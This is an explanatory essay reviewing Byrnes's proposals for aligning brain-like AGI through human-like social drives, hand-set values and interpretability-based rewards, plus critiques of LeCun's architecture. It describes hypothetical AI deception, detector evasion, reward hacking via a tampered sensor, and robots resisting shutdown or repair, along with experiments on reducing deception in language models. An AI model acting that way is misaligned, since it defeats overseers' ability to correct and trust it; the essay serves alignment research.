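The Steering Subsystem would have to react when another person suffers, although it can't interpret the unlabelled patterns in the world model. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. Social reactions can depend on fine details of those patterns. Learning that Xiu finds you cute could cause a completely different reaction from learning that Fang does, although the brain stores both facts in the same kind of data.

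Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Sam has a domineering boss called Zoe.

1. Built-in detectors in Sam's brainstem respond to simple signs of a person, such as a face, a gait or a voice. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.
2. A short-term predictor learns which of Sam's thoughts tend to come with the flag. It can then switch the flag on when Zoe is absent and Sam is only thinking about her.
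3. The flag draws Sam's attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the signals of his own body. The part of his cortex that models feelings no longer has to match what he feels himself, so it settles on whatever feeling fits Zoe. If she seems stressed, it settles on stress.
4. Another predictor has learned from Sam's own experience to turn the cortex's pattern for stress into a signal that built-in code can use. It now outputs that signal. Because the flag is on, the code treats the stress as Zoe's.

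The last predictor must not learn from Zoe's stress. Suppose it has learned to output 8 for the stress pattern, and Sam notices Zoe's stress while he is calm, so his body's signal is 0. The error would be 0 − 8 = −8, and repeated corrections would teach the predictor to ignore other people's stress. Byrnes therefore proposes that it learn only while Sam is paying attention to his own body.

Sam has a separate predictor whose context is what he sees. It learns to predict that he will be stressed when he talks with Zoe, whatever she feels. Built-in code can therefore receive both facts at once, that Zoe is calm and that Sam is about to be stressed.

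The circuit passes on only feelings. If Sam imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his Steering Subsystem can't use that thought because it has no concept of a saxophone, but it does have built-in signals for things like pain, cold and arousal. Byrnes also doesn't think Sam has to take Zoe's perspective in any rich sense. A brief learned association between Zoe and a feeling is enough.

### From another's feeling to a motive

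Recognizing a feeling doesn't yet make Sam care about it. Byrnes adds a "compassion / spite circuit", which uses the signal for whether the other person feels pleasure or displeasure. A built-in friend-or-enemy setting determines whether that signal counts for or against a thought. Sam's own momentary arousal on noticing the person, which tracks how important the encounter feels, makes the effect larger or smaller. With invented numbers, the rule might be:

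change in valence = friend setting × arousal × the other's apparent pleasure

| Who is in pain | Friend setting | Arousal | Apparent pleasure | Change in valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly neighbour | +1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| A boss whom Sam likes | +1 | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| Someone who seems unimportant | +1 | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |
| An enemy | −1 | 2 | −4 | +8 |

The same circuit would therefore produce compassion for friends and pleasure at an enemy's pain. Byrnes does not explain most of the friend setting, though he suggests that people who often bring good things come to count as friends.

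Some evidence comes from rats, which will free a trapped rat, but only if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as a built-in reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. He is very confident about the person detectors and the short-term predictors, fairly confident about the shift of attention, and much less confident about the compassion circuit. Nobody has located the flag or the friend setting in the brain. He suggests that experimenters first find a built-in face detector and then examine each group of neurons that receives its signals.

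### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output according to whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you. Two of the resulting rewards matter most for AGI. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant when a friend is happy and unpleasant when a friend suffers. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant when a friend feels good about you.

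He now thinks the desire for approval follows from when the compassion circuit is most active, though he once assumed it needed its own circuit. When Zoe makes eye contact with Sam, Sam's person detectors respond strongly, and Zoe is nearly always thinking about him at that moment. Any pleasure she feels then is therefore mostly about Sam, so he learns to want her to feel pleased about him.

Both rewards can come from a thought alone. In Byrnes's example, if only the sight of a spider triggered negative reward, people would learn to respond by closing their eyes. A predictor that feeds into the reward function prevents this, because it also triggers negative reward when a person believes a spider is near. Similarly, the thought of a friend suffering in another country can feel bad, and so can the thought of what an admired person would say.

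Byrnes thinks imagined approval triggers reward thousands of times a day in most people. For example, he thinks someone saving for a car enjoys feeling proud of the plan from the first day, although they appear to be accepting three months of discomfort for a later benefit.

Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* that a robot that earned hidden button presses for following rules would come to want someone to notice it following them, rather than develop the same pride. Approval Reward differs because it responds to Sam's thoughts about himself, including thoughts about his own desires, which his friends can't see. He therefore comes to want to have the desires that his friends would admire.

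This affects whether a system accepts correction. An AGI that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal. But if Sam admires people who change their minds, he may welcome a change in his own goals. Byrnes thinks this is why deference and openness to change seem natural to people and would be unnatural in an AGI without a reward modelled on human social drives. No AGI would have that reward unless its programmers coded it, and he says they don't yet know how.

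### What Byrnes would put in an AGI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a team that has already built a powerful, ruthless AGI and asks him what reward function to use. He would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out spite by fixing the friend setting at a positive value. The AGI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. However, an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognize it in others, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

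Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AGI that wanted only to maximize pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes wants Approval Reward to counter this by making the AGI proud of respecting people's wishes. He reasons that very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else, so some strength in between should work. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since the AGI might go from indifferent to dangerous as sympathy increases, with no safe range in between. He also doesn't know what the right strength would be.

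The code would need three things:

- **Labels for human emotions.** The AGI could have human-like emotions and recognize them in others, as Sam does. Alternatively, it could learn about emotions from videos, and programmers could then find those concepts inside it and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second method. Either would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.
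- **Attention to people.** Ordinary image and speech classifiers could detect faces and voices and direct the AGI's attention to what those people feel. A small reward for paying attention to people would help.
- **Social experience.** Videos could train sympathy, but approval requires conversations with people who can judge the AGI. Programmers could choose whose approval counts, which is more than the parents of teenagers can do.

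An AGI that wants approval could learn to seem honest without being honest, even if its designers choose the right person for it to please.

Byrnes prefers to start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. If a built-in drive made confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, the AGI might come to admire others who cared about the truth and take pride in finding and sharing it. He believes this is how he became scrupulous about honesty. However, he is still unsure about part of the mechanism, and his account of his own character is weak evidence that the design would work in an AGI.

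He would most like to have such a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" study how the world could protect itself from rogue superintelligence and then discuss the options with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail. The AGI might be wrong, people might not believe it, or it might care so much about the future that it escapes to act on its own. He still prefers this kind of AGI to one that simply wants to be helpful, because people often see a polite assistant as more helpful than one that keeps insisting they are mistaken.

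A reader suggested relying on risk aversion, so that the AGI would prefer a small, certain reward to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that a bad plan that pleased its judges could earn the same reward as an honest one. People could stop checking the plans and let the AGI act alone, but then it could take what it wanted without much risk.

He also admits that he can't resolve two dilemmas. One is the choice between updating the AGI's desires too much and too little. The other is whether to fix values such as "torture is bad". Fixing them prevents moral growth and may make the system brittle, but leaving them open makes its future aims unpredictable. He tentatively favours continued learning and open values, because human societies already live with those risks.

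### Empathy in artificial agents

Nobody has tested Byrnes's full circuit in an artificial agent, but researchers have tried simpler signals. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others similarly. The idea comes from brain scans of unusually altruistic people, whose brain responses to their own pain and to other people's pain overlapped more than usual.

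In the main test, a model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object from one of two rooms. Bob asks the model which room to try, and the researchers count an answer as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap object. The training used pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The training reduced the squared difference between the model's internal activity at one layer on the two prompts. The researchers repeated the training five times for each model and tested each result on 250 examples with new objects and rooms.

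| Model | Deceptive before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability fell slightly in the two larger models, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5 on a standard test. The models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own at least 95% of the time. In a treasure hunt not used in training, deception fell to zero in the larger models but stayed at 99.7% in the smallest. In an escape-room story, the smallest model still deceived Bob 59.2% of the time.

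These effects are large, but they have a simpler explanation than honesty or concern for Bob. A model choosing a room to get the expensive object for itself would name the room that contains it. Training the model to treat Bob's prompt the same way could merely teach it to name that room for Bob too. A better test would include cases where the honest answer is the other room, such as when Bob wants to avoid the expensive object.

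Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a small blue agent that knew which of two landmarks was the goal. A red agent didn't know, and tended to follow the blue one. The blue agent was rewarded for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark. The researchers then trained the blue agent to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was nearby, while still rewarding it for deception. Its behaviour became much closer to that of an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But the blue agent has to react to the red agent to deceive it, so this training may have worked by making the blue agent ignore the red one.

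Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) took a more biological approach in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms*. They used simulated inhibitory neurons to turn an agent's empathy up or down. They report that agents with more empathy made more altruistic choices, which matches experiments on people. This shows that an empathy signal can change an agent's choices, though they built it in for that purpose.

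Empathy can also make an agent easy to exploit. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed agents that give away part of their reward according to the relationships they have learned, to help them cooperate with partners without being exploited. This approach resembles Byrnes's friend setting, but he would fix that setting at positive for an AGI, so his AGI would need some other protection against people who manipulated its sympathy.

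Understanding others isn't enough to make an agent kind, since a confidence trickster also needs to know what people believe and feel. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) calls an agent empathetic if it models others' beliefs and feelings, and notes that it could use this knowledge to cooperate or to compete.

None of these experiments tests the main difficulties for an AGI. In the overlap experiments, the researchers chose by hand which inputs represented the self and the other, so the agents never had to find a person in an unlabelled world model. The experiments also don't show whether a capable planner would keep its empathy after learning to fake it or becoming far more powerful than the people around it.

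### People who lack compassion

Some people show little compassion or guilt. Byrnes suspects that the most typical sociopaths have unusually low arousal. Since arousal multiplies the output of the compassion circuit, their sympathy and desire for approval would be weak, while their hunger would be normal. If this is right, sociopaths support his claim that social drives explain why most people aren't ruthless, and they show that an AGI with the right circuit could still be ruthless if the circuit were set wrongly.

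Small differences in attention could matter too. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit would be active mainly when others are thinking about her, so she would crave admiration and feel less compassion. Programmers would need a theory of how each setting shapes adult character. Nobody has one, and Byrnes plans to look for it in research on personality differences.

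### Kindness that doesn't reach everyone

Sympathy gives people a reason to look away from suffering as well as a reason to help. If a friend's pain makes Sam feel bad, he can stop the feeling by thinking about something else, or by persuading himself that the friend is an enemy, unimportant, not fully human, or really doing fine. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues likewise report in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can lead people to dehumanize other groups. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to suffering than that they look away. He thinks they do so partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate, which is an effect of Approval Reward.

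Locking the friend-or-enemy setting to "friend" would stop an AGI from treating anyone as an enemy, but the AGI could still fail to care about people in other ways. A built-in face detector might force it to notice people who were present, but would be less effective at making it consider people it affected only through a long plan. The AGI could also care about too many things, for example by spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

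Byrnes leans towards tuning the AGI to care about people and relying on people's concern for animals to protect animals. He thinks most people want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. This approach could give the AGI a human bias, because people often accept animal suffering when preventing it would require a large sacrifice.

### Kindness under extreme power

People may behave well partly because they could get caught. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* links pride and shame to how much others value us, which affected whether our ancestors received help. A superintelligence wouldn't need help, and if it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

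In the *Notes*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether human-like social drives would keep an AGI honest when it can't be caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and an AGI that was certain of escaping detection might not have that thought. But he also worries about telling lies that wouldn't upset the listener, and he doesn't mind annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters more to him than the risk of exposure. People can even care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it.

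Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew as a powerful person who stayed decent. Lee held power for 30 years and, Byrnes thinks, remained fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Lee never had absolute power. Byrnes believes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motives form in the right way. This partly addresses the worry that Approval Reward would teach an AGI to avoid only the deception that gets detected, but it doesn't show how to produce the right kind of pride in a machine.

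An AGI that wanted everyone to feel pleasure and was proud of following social norms might also gradually change the norms until they allowed it to drug everyone. Byrnes replies that an AGI with foresight could recognize where these changes would lead and disapprove. Its disapproval would prevent this only if its pride were strong enough to counter its desire for everyone to feel pleasure. Human experience is a poor guide here, because people develop these drives in human bodies, at human speed, among others of roughly equal ability.

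### What people might owe such a system

If an AGI had human-like emotions, people might have moral duties towards it. Negative reward might hurt, and rejection might cause something like shame. Engineers normally train, copy and delete many versions of a system, which would be hard to justify if each version could suffer.

A 2025 research report from the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposes that AI could learn empathy by watching how people treat one another, and assumes that AI has no real experience of pain. Someone could accept that assumption for a system that only observes people and still be unsure about one that copies the brain's circuits for pain and pleasure. Copying a circuit's function removes one obvious difference between the machine and an animal, though it doesn't prove that the copy feels anything.

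Labelling emotion concepts that the AGI had learned from videos might avoid the problem, because the AGI wouldn't need to have those emotions. But Byrnes doesn't know whether an AGI without human-like emotions could become proud of honesty in the way he hopes. If it couldn't, designers would have to either give up the safer motive or risk creating something that can suffer.

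## Setting learned values directly and deciding when to stop training them

A designer could write some of the critic's values by hand instead of relying on reward to produce good ones. The designer would wait until the AGI had learned a concept such as "human flourishing" or "being helpful", find that concept in the world model and give it a very high value. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes lists this as one of two "sketchy" alignment plans he has had in mind since at least 2022.

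### Giving a concept value by hand

Byrnes illustrates the idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* by imagining that the person you admire most tells you the moon is awesome, and this makes an enormous impression on you. You might start gazing at the moon, collect moon-themed cards and volunteer as an astronaut. Only the value of the concept "moon" has changed, but the critic scores a thought roughly by adding up the values of its parts, so every thought that includes the moon becomes more attractive.

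In Byrnes's model, every chain of reasons ends in something that simply feels good, and a concept such as the moon can be that endpoint if its value is high enough. He accepts that calling the moon itself good or bad makes little sense, since it is neither an action nor an outcome.

For an AGI, the procedure would have roughly five steps, and each can fail:

1. Train the system until it understands "human flourishing", but stop before it is able and willing to resist the edit. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points. He suggests isolating the system, or letting it only watch and predict at first.
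2. Find the concept by playing videos and recording which parts of the world model become active when someone says "human flourishing". Those parts might instead represent a person saying the words, so the designers would have to check when else they become active and what they connect to. The AGI must also understand that the real world is real and videos are not, which might take some training in a robot body.
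3. Give the concept a very high value and set everything else to zero. The system might then neglect to charge its battery, because charging has no value unless it thinks of the flourishing that will follow. Byrnes would therefore let the old values fade gradually while TD learning gives new value to useful steps.
4. Limit later learning so that the edited value can't fade and no other desire can rival it. Byrnes expects a means to get less value than its end, but the difference may be small. In the rat's maze, the corridor settled at 9 and the junction at 10. An AGI that thought about its purpose in life might choose one of the means.
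5. Let the system act. The designers no longer control how its concept of flourishing changes as it learns. It might forbid people to enhance themselves, because enhanced people match the concept poorly, or replace people with an endless video game about simulated ones.

Byrnes chose flourishing as his example partly because it is easier to find than helpfulness. To find "I am being helpful", the designers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and its actions might look the same if it were pretending. Showing it videos of other people doesn't solve this, because watching Alice deceive Bob is different from deceiving someone yourself. One reader suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of its own actions. That would make clear whose honesty was in question, but the labels would still reflect only whether the AGI seemed honest.

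He is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when a new situation no longer fits the AGI's concepts, but he has no good answer for what should happen next. If the monitor rejects every plan that involves such a situation, the AGI may end up doing nothing, and its programmers will be tempted to weaken the monitor until the AGI does something useful. The AGI could instead be motivated to ask people for guidance. But that motivation also depends on learned concepts, which might not clearly apply if the supervisor was drunk or the AGI had asked a leading question.

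In 2023, Byrnes said he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and he has since become more pessimistic. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* gives a more hopeful assessment, describing his plan as one of two that are unusually specific and practical, though untested.

### The predictors as a reading of thoughts

Editing a value requires some interpretability, which means knowing what the activity inside a learned network represents. Byrnes's design already includes a crude form of this, which he calls "ersatz interpretability". Each Thought Assessor scores the current thought on a fixed question, such as whether it involves eating. This falls far short of explaining any given part of the world model, but it works even when nobody understands the thought.

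The designers of an AGI could choose their own questions for its Thought Assessors to score. Byrnes imagines 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for each word in a dictionary, whose scores programmers would use only for monitoring and debugging. A much smaller set would feed into the reward. One might score whether the AGI is being helpful, and another whether an ethical person would plausibly do the same thing.

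He would combine these scores using a rule, such as requiring every score to be above zero, rather than simply adding them. A plan that scored 100 for helpfulness and −40 for ethics would fail that rule, even though its total would be 60. Because the rule is ordinary code, programmers could change it at any time. The AGI's long-term plans would change at once, much as nausea makes even next week's cake unappealing.

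### Rewarding what a detector reads

The standard objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022 and Zvi Mowshowitz in 2025, is that training a system against a detector teaches it to evade the detector. Suppose a network represents the plan "hide the fault" with a detected deception level of 1, and the designers subtract 10 times that level from the reward. Training can increase the reward by making the network give up the plan. It can also change how the network represents the plan so that the detected level falls to 0.1, which cuts the penalty from 10 to 1 while the deception continues.

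Byrnes considers this argument entirely correct but incomplete. In February 2026 he defended research into such rewards, because he thinks the human brain uses one. People feel bad when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so their reward must respond to something inside their learned world model.

He argues that the brain avoids the obvious failure because it stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Predictive learning shapes the world model, while reward shapes the critic. In the example, the penalty would lower the critic's value for "hide the fault", but the world model would still represent the plan as deceptive, because it is, so the detector would still work. A language model has no such division, so the same training can change both what it does and the activity that the detector reads.

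The defence works only if the reward can't directly change the part that the detector reads. This may be hard, because Byrnes's Thought Generator contains both the world model and the actor, which learns from reward. An engineer would have to keep the actor's learning separate from the world model's. One reader suggested trying something similar in a language model with gradient routing, a method that confines each update to chosen parts of a network. But nobody knows whether a language model has parts that hold its desires and not its beliefs.

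On 13 February, Byrnes added that even this protection is incomplete. Suppose the world model already contains two deceptive plans, and only one of them sets off the detector. The reward wouldn't create the undetected plan, but it would reinforce that plan if the system happened to try it. The system could also reach the undetected plan gradually, through plans that were each a little harder to detect. He concludes that the approach may not be viable, but isn't obviously doomed.

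### Tests on language models

The interpretability company Goodfire has tested a different way to protect the detector. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own hallucinations, or false claims presented as fact. They used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity.

To train the probes, the researchers gave the model questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, checked the claims in the model's answers, and the probes learned to predict those judgements. When a probe then flagged a claim as doubtful, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Another probe scored each retraction or correction, and that score formed part of the reward.

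The scoring probe read activity from a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processed the new text, not from the model in training. Training therefore couldn't lower the probe's accuracy by rearranging the activity it read.

Hallucinations fell by 58% when the probes were running and the model chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the errors that the corrections fixed. The untrained model cut hallucinations by roughly 31% when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections, which suggests that much of the benefit didn't depend on the new reward.

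Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned to cheat. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. In the run they checked, the scoring probe worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. But Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so the model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without the results showing it. The researchers also acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to evade the probe.

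The frozen copy protects the detector, but it reads only the text that the trained model produces. The reward therefore depends on visible output, which makes it behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. The trained model could represent a statement as false and still earn a high reward for it if the copy represented it as true. Byrnes wants a reward that responds to the system's own beliefs, and this experiment doesn't test one.

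Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that simpler methods fail. For example, if a model is learning maths from text written in pirate slang, an engineer might try to delete the pirate part of each update, but the model eventually finds another way to represent the slang. The essay proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. That would help only if the second set still worked on a model that fooled the first.

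In a second Goodfire experiment, the researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to remove. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, altered 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to teach it traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness. One of their remedies was to subtract a score for the unwanted trait from the reward:

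new reward = old reward − strength × trait score

This substantially reduced the traits compared with training on the altered data alone, though some traits fell more than others. The result is encouraging for faults that designers can name in advance. A scheming system would be harder to correct, because the designers might not know which concept to subtract.

Honesty is closer to what Byrnes needs, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The researchers examined their detector on one example and found that it depended heavily on whether an answer was true, but also somewhat on irrelevant cues. They wrote an answer by hand that fooled it.

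*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a reward that a model gets for correct answers and for stated reasoning that matches the strategy a probe detects inside it. The model could earn the second part of the reward by describing its real strategy. If the probe reads the model as it trains, the model could also earn that part by changing what the probe detects, so a better match wouldn't by itself prove that the model had become more honest.

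### Four doubts about interpretability

Some people have told Byrnes that interpretability will make brain-like AGI safe. He supports the research and would use it as part of a plan, but he gives four reasons not to depend on it:

- Some entries in the world model may resist description. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of learned tricks that nobody could easily put into words.
- Even if careful study can explain one entry, there may be millions.
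- A brain-like AGI keeps learning as it runs, so its designers might have to pause it again and again to update their analysis.
- A company that keeps pausing its AGI could lose to a less careful competitor that lets its own run at full speed.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* responds to the problem of numbers by suggesting that if a world model stores all its knowledge in a consistent format, researchers who worked out the format might be able to interpret the whole model at once. But Byrnes's last two doubts would remain unless they could do this quickly and repeatedly. So far, attempts to use elaborate maps of a model's concepts for practical jobs such as lie detection have generally done no better than simpler methods, according to *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

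### Updating too much or too little

No matter how an AGI gets its values, its designers have to decide how much to let later rewards change them. They can't stop the AGI from learning facts, because it needs to understand the world to be useful. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes therefore considers pausing only the process that updates desires.

Suppose an AGI runs a town's water supply, and its reward is a purity score from a sensor. In the first month, the town's water is always both clean and chlorinated, and it scores 8. The critic has no data that separates the two features, so it assigns "clean town water" and "chlorine" a value of 4 each. Then a parasite that survives chlorine but not ultraviolet light gets into the reservoir. On maintenance days, a technician leaves the sensor in a jug of bottled water, which scores 10 whatever is coming out of the taps.

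| Plan | Reward | Value if updates stop after a month | Value if updates continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the water with ultraviolet light | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Add more chlorine | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Leave the sensor in the jug | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If updates stop after a month, the AGI keeps its early mistake of valuing the useless chlorine as much as the ultraviolet light, however many people fall ill. If updates continue, it learns to prefer the light, but it also learns to value the jug. With a learning rate of 0.5, the jug's value rises to 5, 7.5 and then 8.75, so after three maintenance days the AGI would rather leave the sensor in the jug than clean the water.

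One reader objected that Byrnes's terms suggest a safe middle ground between two problems, when a system can have both at once. If the three maintenance days had fallen in the first month, stopping the updates would have preserved the loophole as well as the mistake about chlorine. The outcome depends on the order of events, so an AGI with few updates is hard to predict. An AGI that keeps updating is at least easier to reason about, because designers can examine the reward function for tricks that would score well.

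Engineers often stop training a network early so that it learns the main pattern in its data and not the accidental details. Byrnes doubts that this would work for desires, because a system may learn an unintended desire before the intended one, and stopping early would then preserve the wrong one. For example, he expects a system to learn "don't get caught misleading people" sooner than "don't mislead people", which is about as simple, because the system gets an immediate signal when someone is annoyed.

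He thinks designers should selectively block updates, as he believes the brain does. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. He would refuse, because thinking about the aliens would itself feel terrible. In his model, the circuit that recognizes other people stops learning when nobody is physically present, so people don't gradually unlearn compassion for those they can't see.

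A reader replied that for most of history, people who saw slaves suffer every day had no objection to slavery. This is a good reason to doubt that the circuit alone produces wide concern for others, although it could still protect whatever concern a person already has. Pausing training can also preserve errors, such as a fear of spiders that persists after thousands of encounters with harmless spiders.

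For the water supply, a selective rule might allow updates only on days when an inspector has tested water from people's taps and confirmed the sensor's score. The AGI would learn to use ultraviolet light, and the jug would keep its value of 0. The AGI couldn't learn from unchecked days that cheating works when nobody is checking, but it would still learn from any trick that fooled the inspector.

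## Judging published designs: LeCun, Sutton, Silver and Hawkins

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, David Silver and Jeff Hawkins have all published designs for AGI that learn by prediction, by reward or by both. The published accounts give the least detail about where each design's values would come from. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes lists groups that he thinks are building AGI in the most dangerous way. The list includes Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab, LeCun's AMI Labs and Numenta, which Hawkins co-founded. It also includes Astera, which employs Byrnes.

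### LeCun's fixed cost

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022. It is a position paper that sketches an architecture inspired by the brain. The system chooses its actions like this:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
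4. A cost module scores those states for what LeCun (2023) calls "discomfort".
5. The actor adjusts the sequence until the total cost is low, then begins to carry it out.

A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for the current task. The world model has to allow for several possible futures. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver who slows down at a junction in case another car fails to stop.

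The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is fixed code that outputs one number for how bad a state is, and the *critic* is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic costs. With the sign reversed, these are the reward function and the value function of a brain-like AGI. However, LeCun compares the fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes assigns to the part of the brain that learns.

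Programmers would write the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests terms for pain, hunger (a low battery), curiosity and the handling of dangerous tools, along with social terms such as pleasure in human company, praise and other people's joy. He bases his safety claim on this code because the system can't learn to change it. According to Meta AI, the intrinsic cost can also penalize violations of hard-coded rules about behaviour. In later talks LeCun has called such terms guardrails. For example, a household robot's cost might rise sharply whenever it held a knife near a person, whatever its task.

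Because the cost module scores predicted states, a guardrail can stop a plan before the robot tries it. This is an advantage over a planner that relies entirely on a learned critic. The critic in the greenhouse could overrate plastic plants because it had never been trained on the zero reward they bring. In LeCun's design, the world model would predict a bench of plastic plants and the intrinsic cost would penalize it immediately, if its code could distinguish plastic from leaves.

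But the fixed cost covers only as much of the future as the planner simulates. If the planner simulates only the next hour, unwatered plants still look healthy at the end of it, and only the critic can signal that they will be dead in a week. The system therefore still depends on a learned estimate for long-term consequences, and the critic may have learned the wrong thing. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on LeCun's proposal, suggests that culture and norms would influence the system through the critic. Since the critic only learns to predict intrinsic cost, it would pick up a norm only if breaking that norm tended to raise the intrinsic cost.

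The configurator is another weak point, because LeCun allows it to adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks. Suppose a plan lowers a robot's other costs by 8 points but brings a knife close to somebody, for which the guardrail adds 20. The plan raises the total cost by 12, so the robot rejects it. If the configurator turns the guardrail down to a quarter of its strength, the guardrail adds only 5, and the robot accepts the plan because it lowers the total by 3. This can happen without any change to the guardrail's code, so a designer would also have to stop the configurator from changing the guardrail's settings.

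### What Byrnes objects to in LeCun's design

Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how AGI will work. But in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that LeCun deals with the system's motives in a few sentence fragments, and that following those fragments would probably produce an AI with no concern for people.

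Hunger, pain and curiosity lead to instrumental convergence, but so do most useful goals, so removing those three terms wouldn't be enough. For instance, a robot that dislikes a low battery will do better by its own standard if it can recharge without asking permission. Treating the robot well wouldn't be enough either, since sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and treating them kindly doesn't make them kind.

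The social terms would therefore have to do most of the work, but LeCun gives no code for them, so Byrnes guesses at some. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans feeling joy?
- Is it in human company?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

A network learns to predict the ratings. The programmers then freeze it and put it in the cost module, where the pain rating is subtracted from the others. With equal weights, a pleasant afternoon might score 7 + 6 + 8 + 2 − 1 = 22. A room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, who keep thanking the robot for leaving the drip on, would score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40, the maximum.

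A planner would also tend to find inputs that the network scores wrongly. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys watching films of happy people and starts to edit its own. It finds that a certain odd texture raises the score sharply, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching the film off.

One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the blind spots less severe. But people would then have to label internal patterns they can't interpret. Someone might feel physically well but be miserable, and the right label would depend on which of these the robot's world model was representing. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its patterns may change while the frozen cost module keeps treating them the same way.

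Another reader suggested that the world model could learn slowly enough for people and safety tools to keep up, perhaps changing little over any five years. This would help with the mismatch, but a system that needed five years to absorb a new idea would be bad at science. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, which also grew out of this discussion, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture to address the problems Byrnes raised. LeCun doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply.

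His general views suggest what he might say. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. Byrnes can accept this, since the robot in his argument seeks control because of its battery. LeCun has also compared AI safety with the safety of turbojets, which engineers achieved by repeatedly refining them. The comparison works well for a robot whose faults engineers can see and correct, but less well for one that can plan to avoid being repaired, as no turbojet can.

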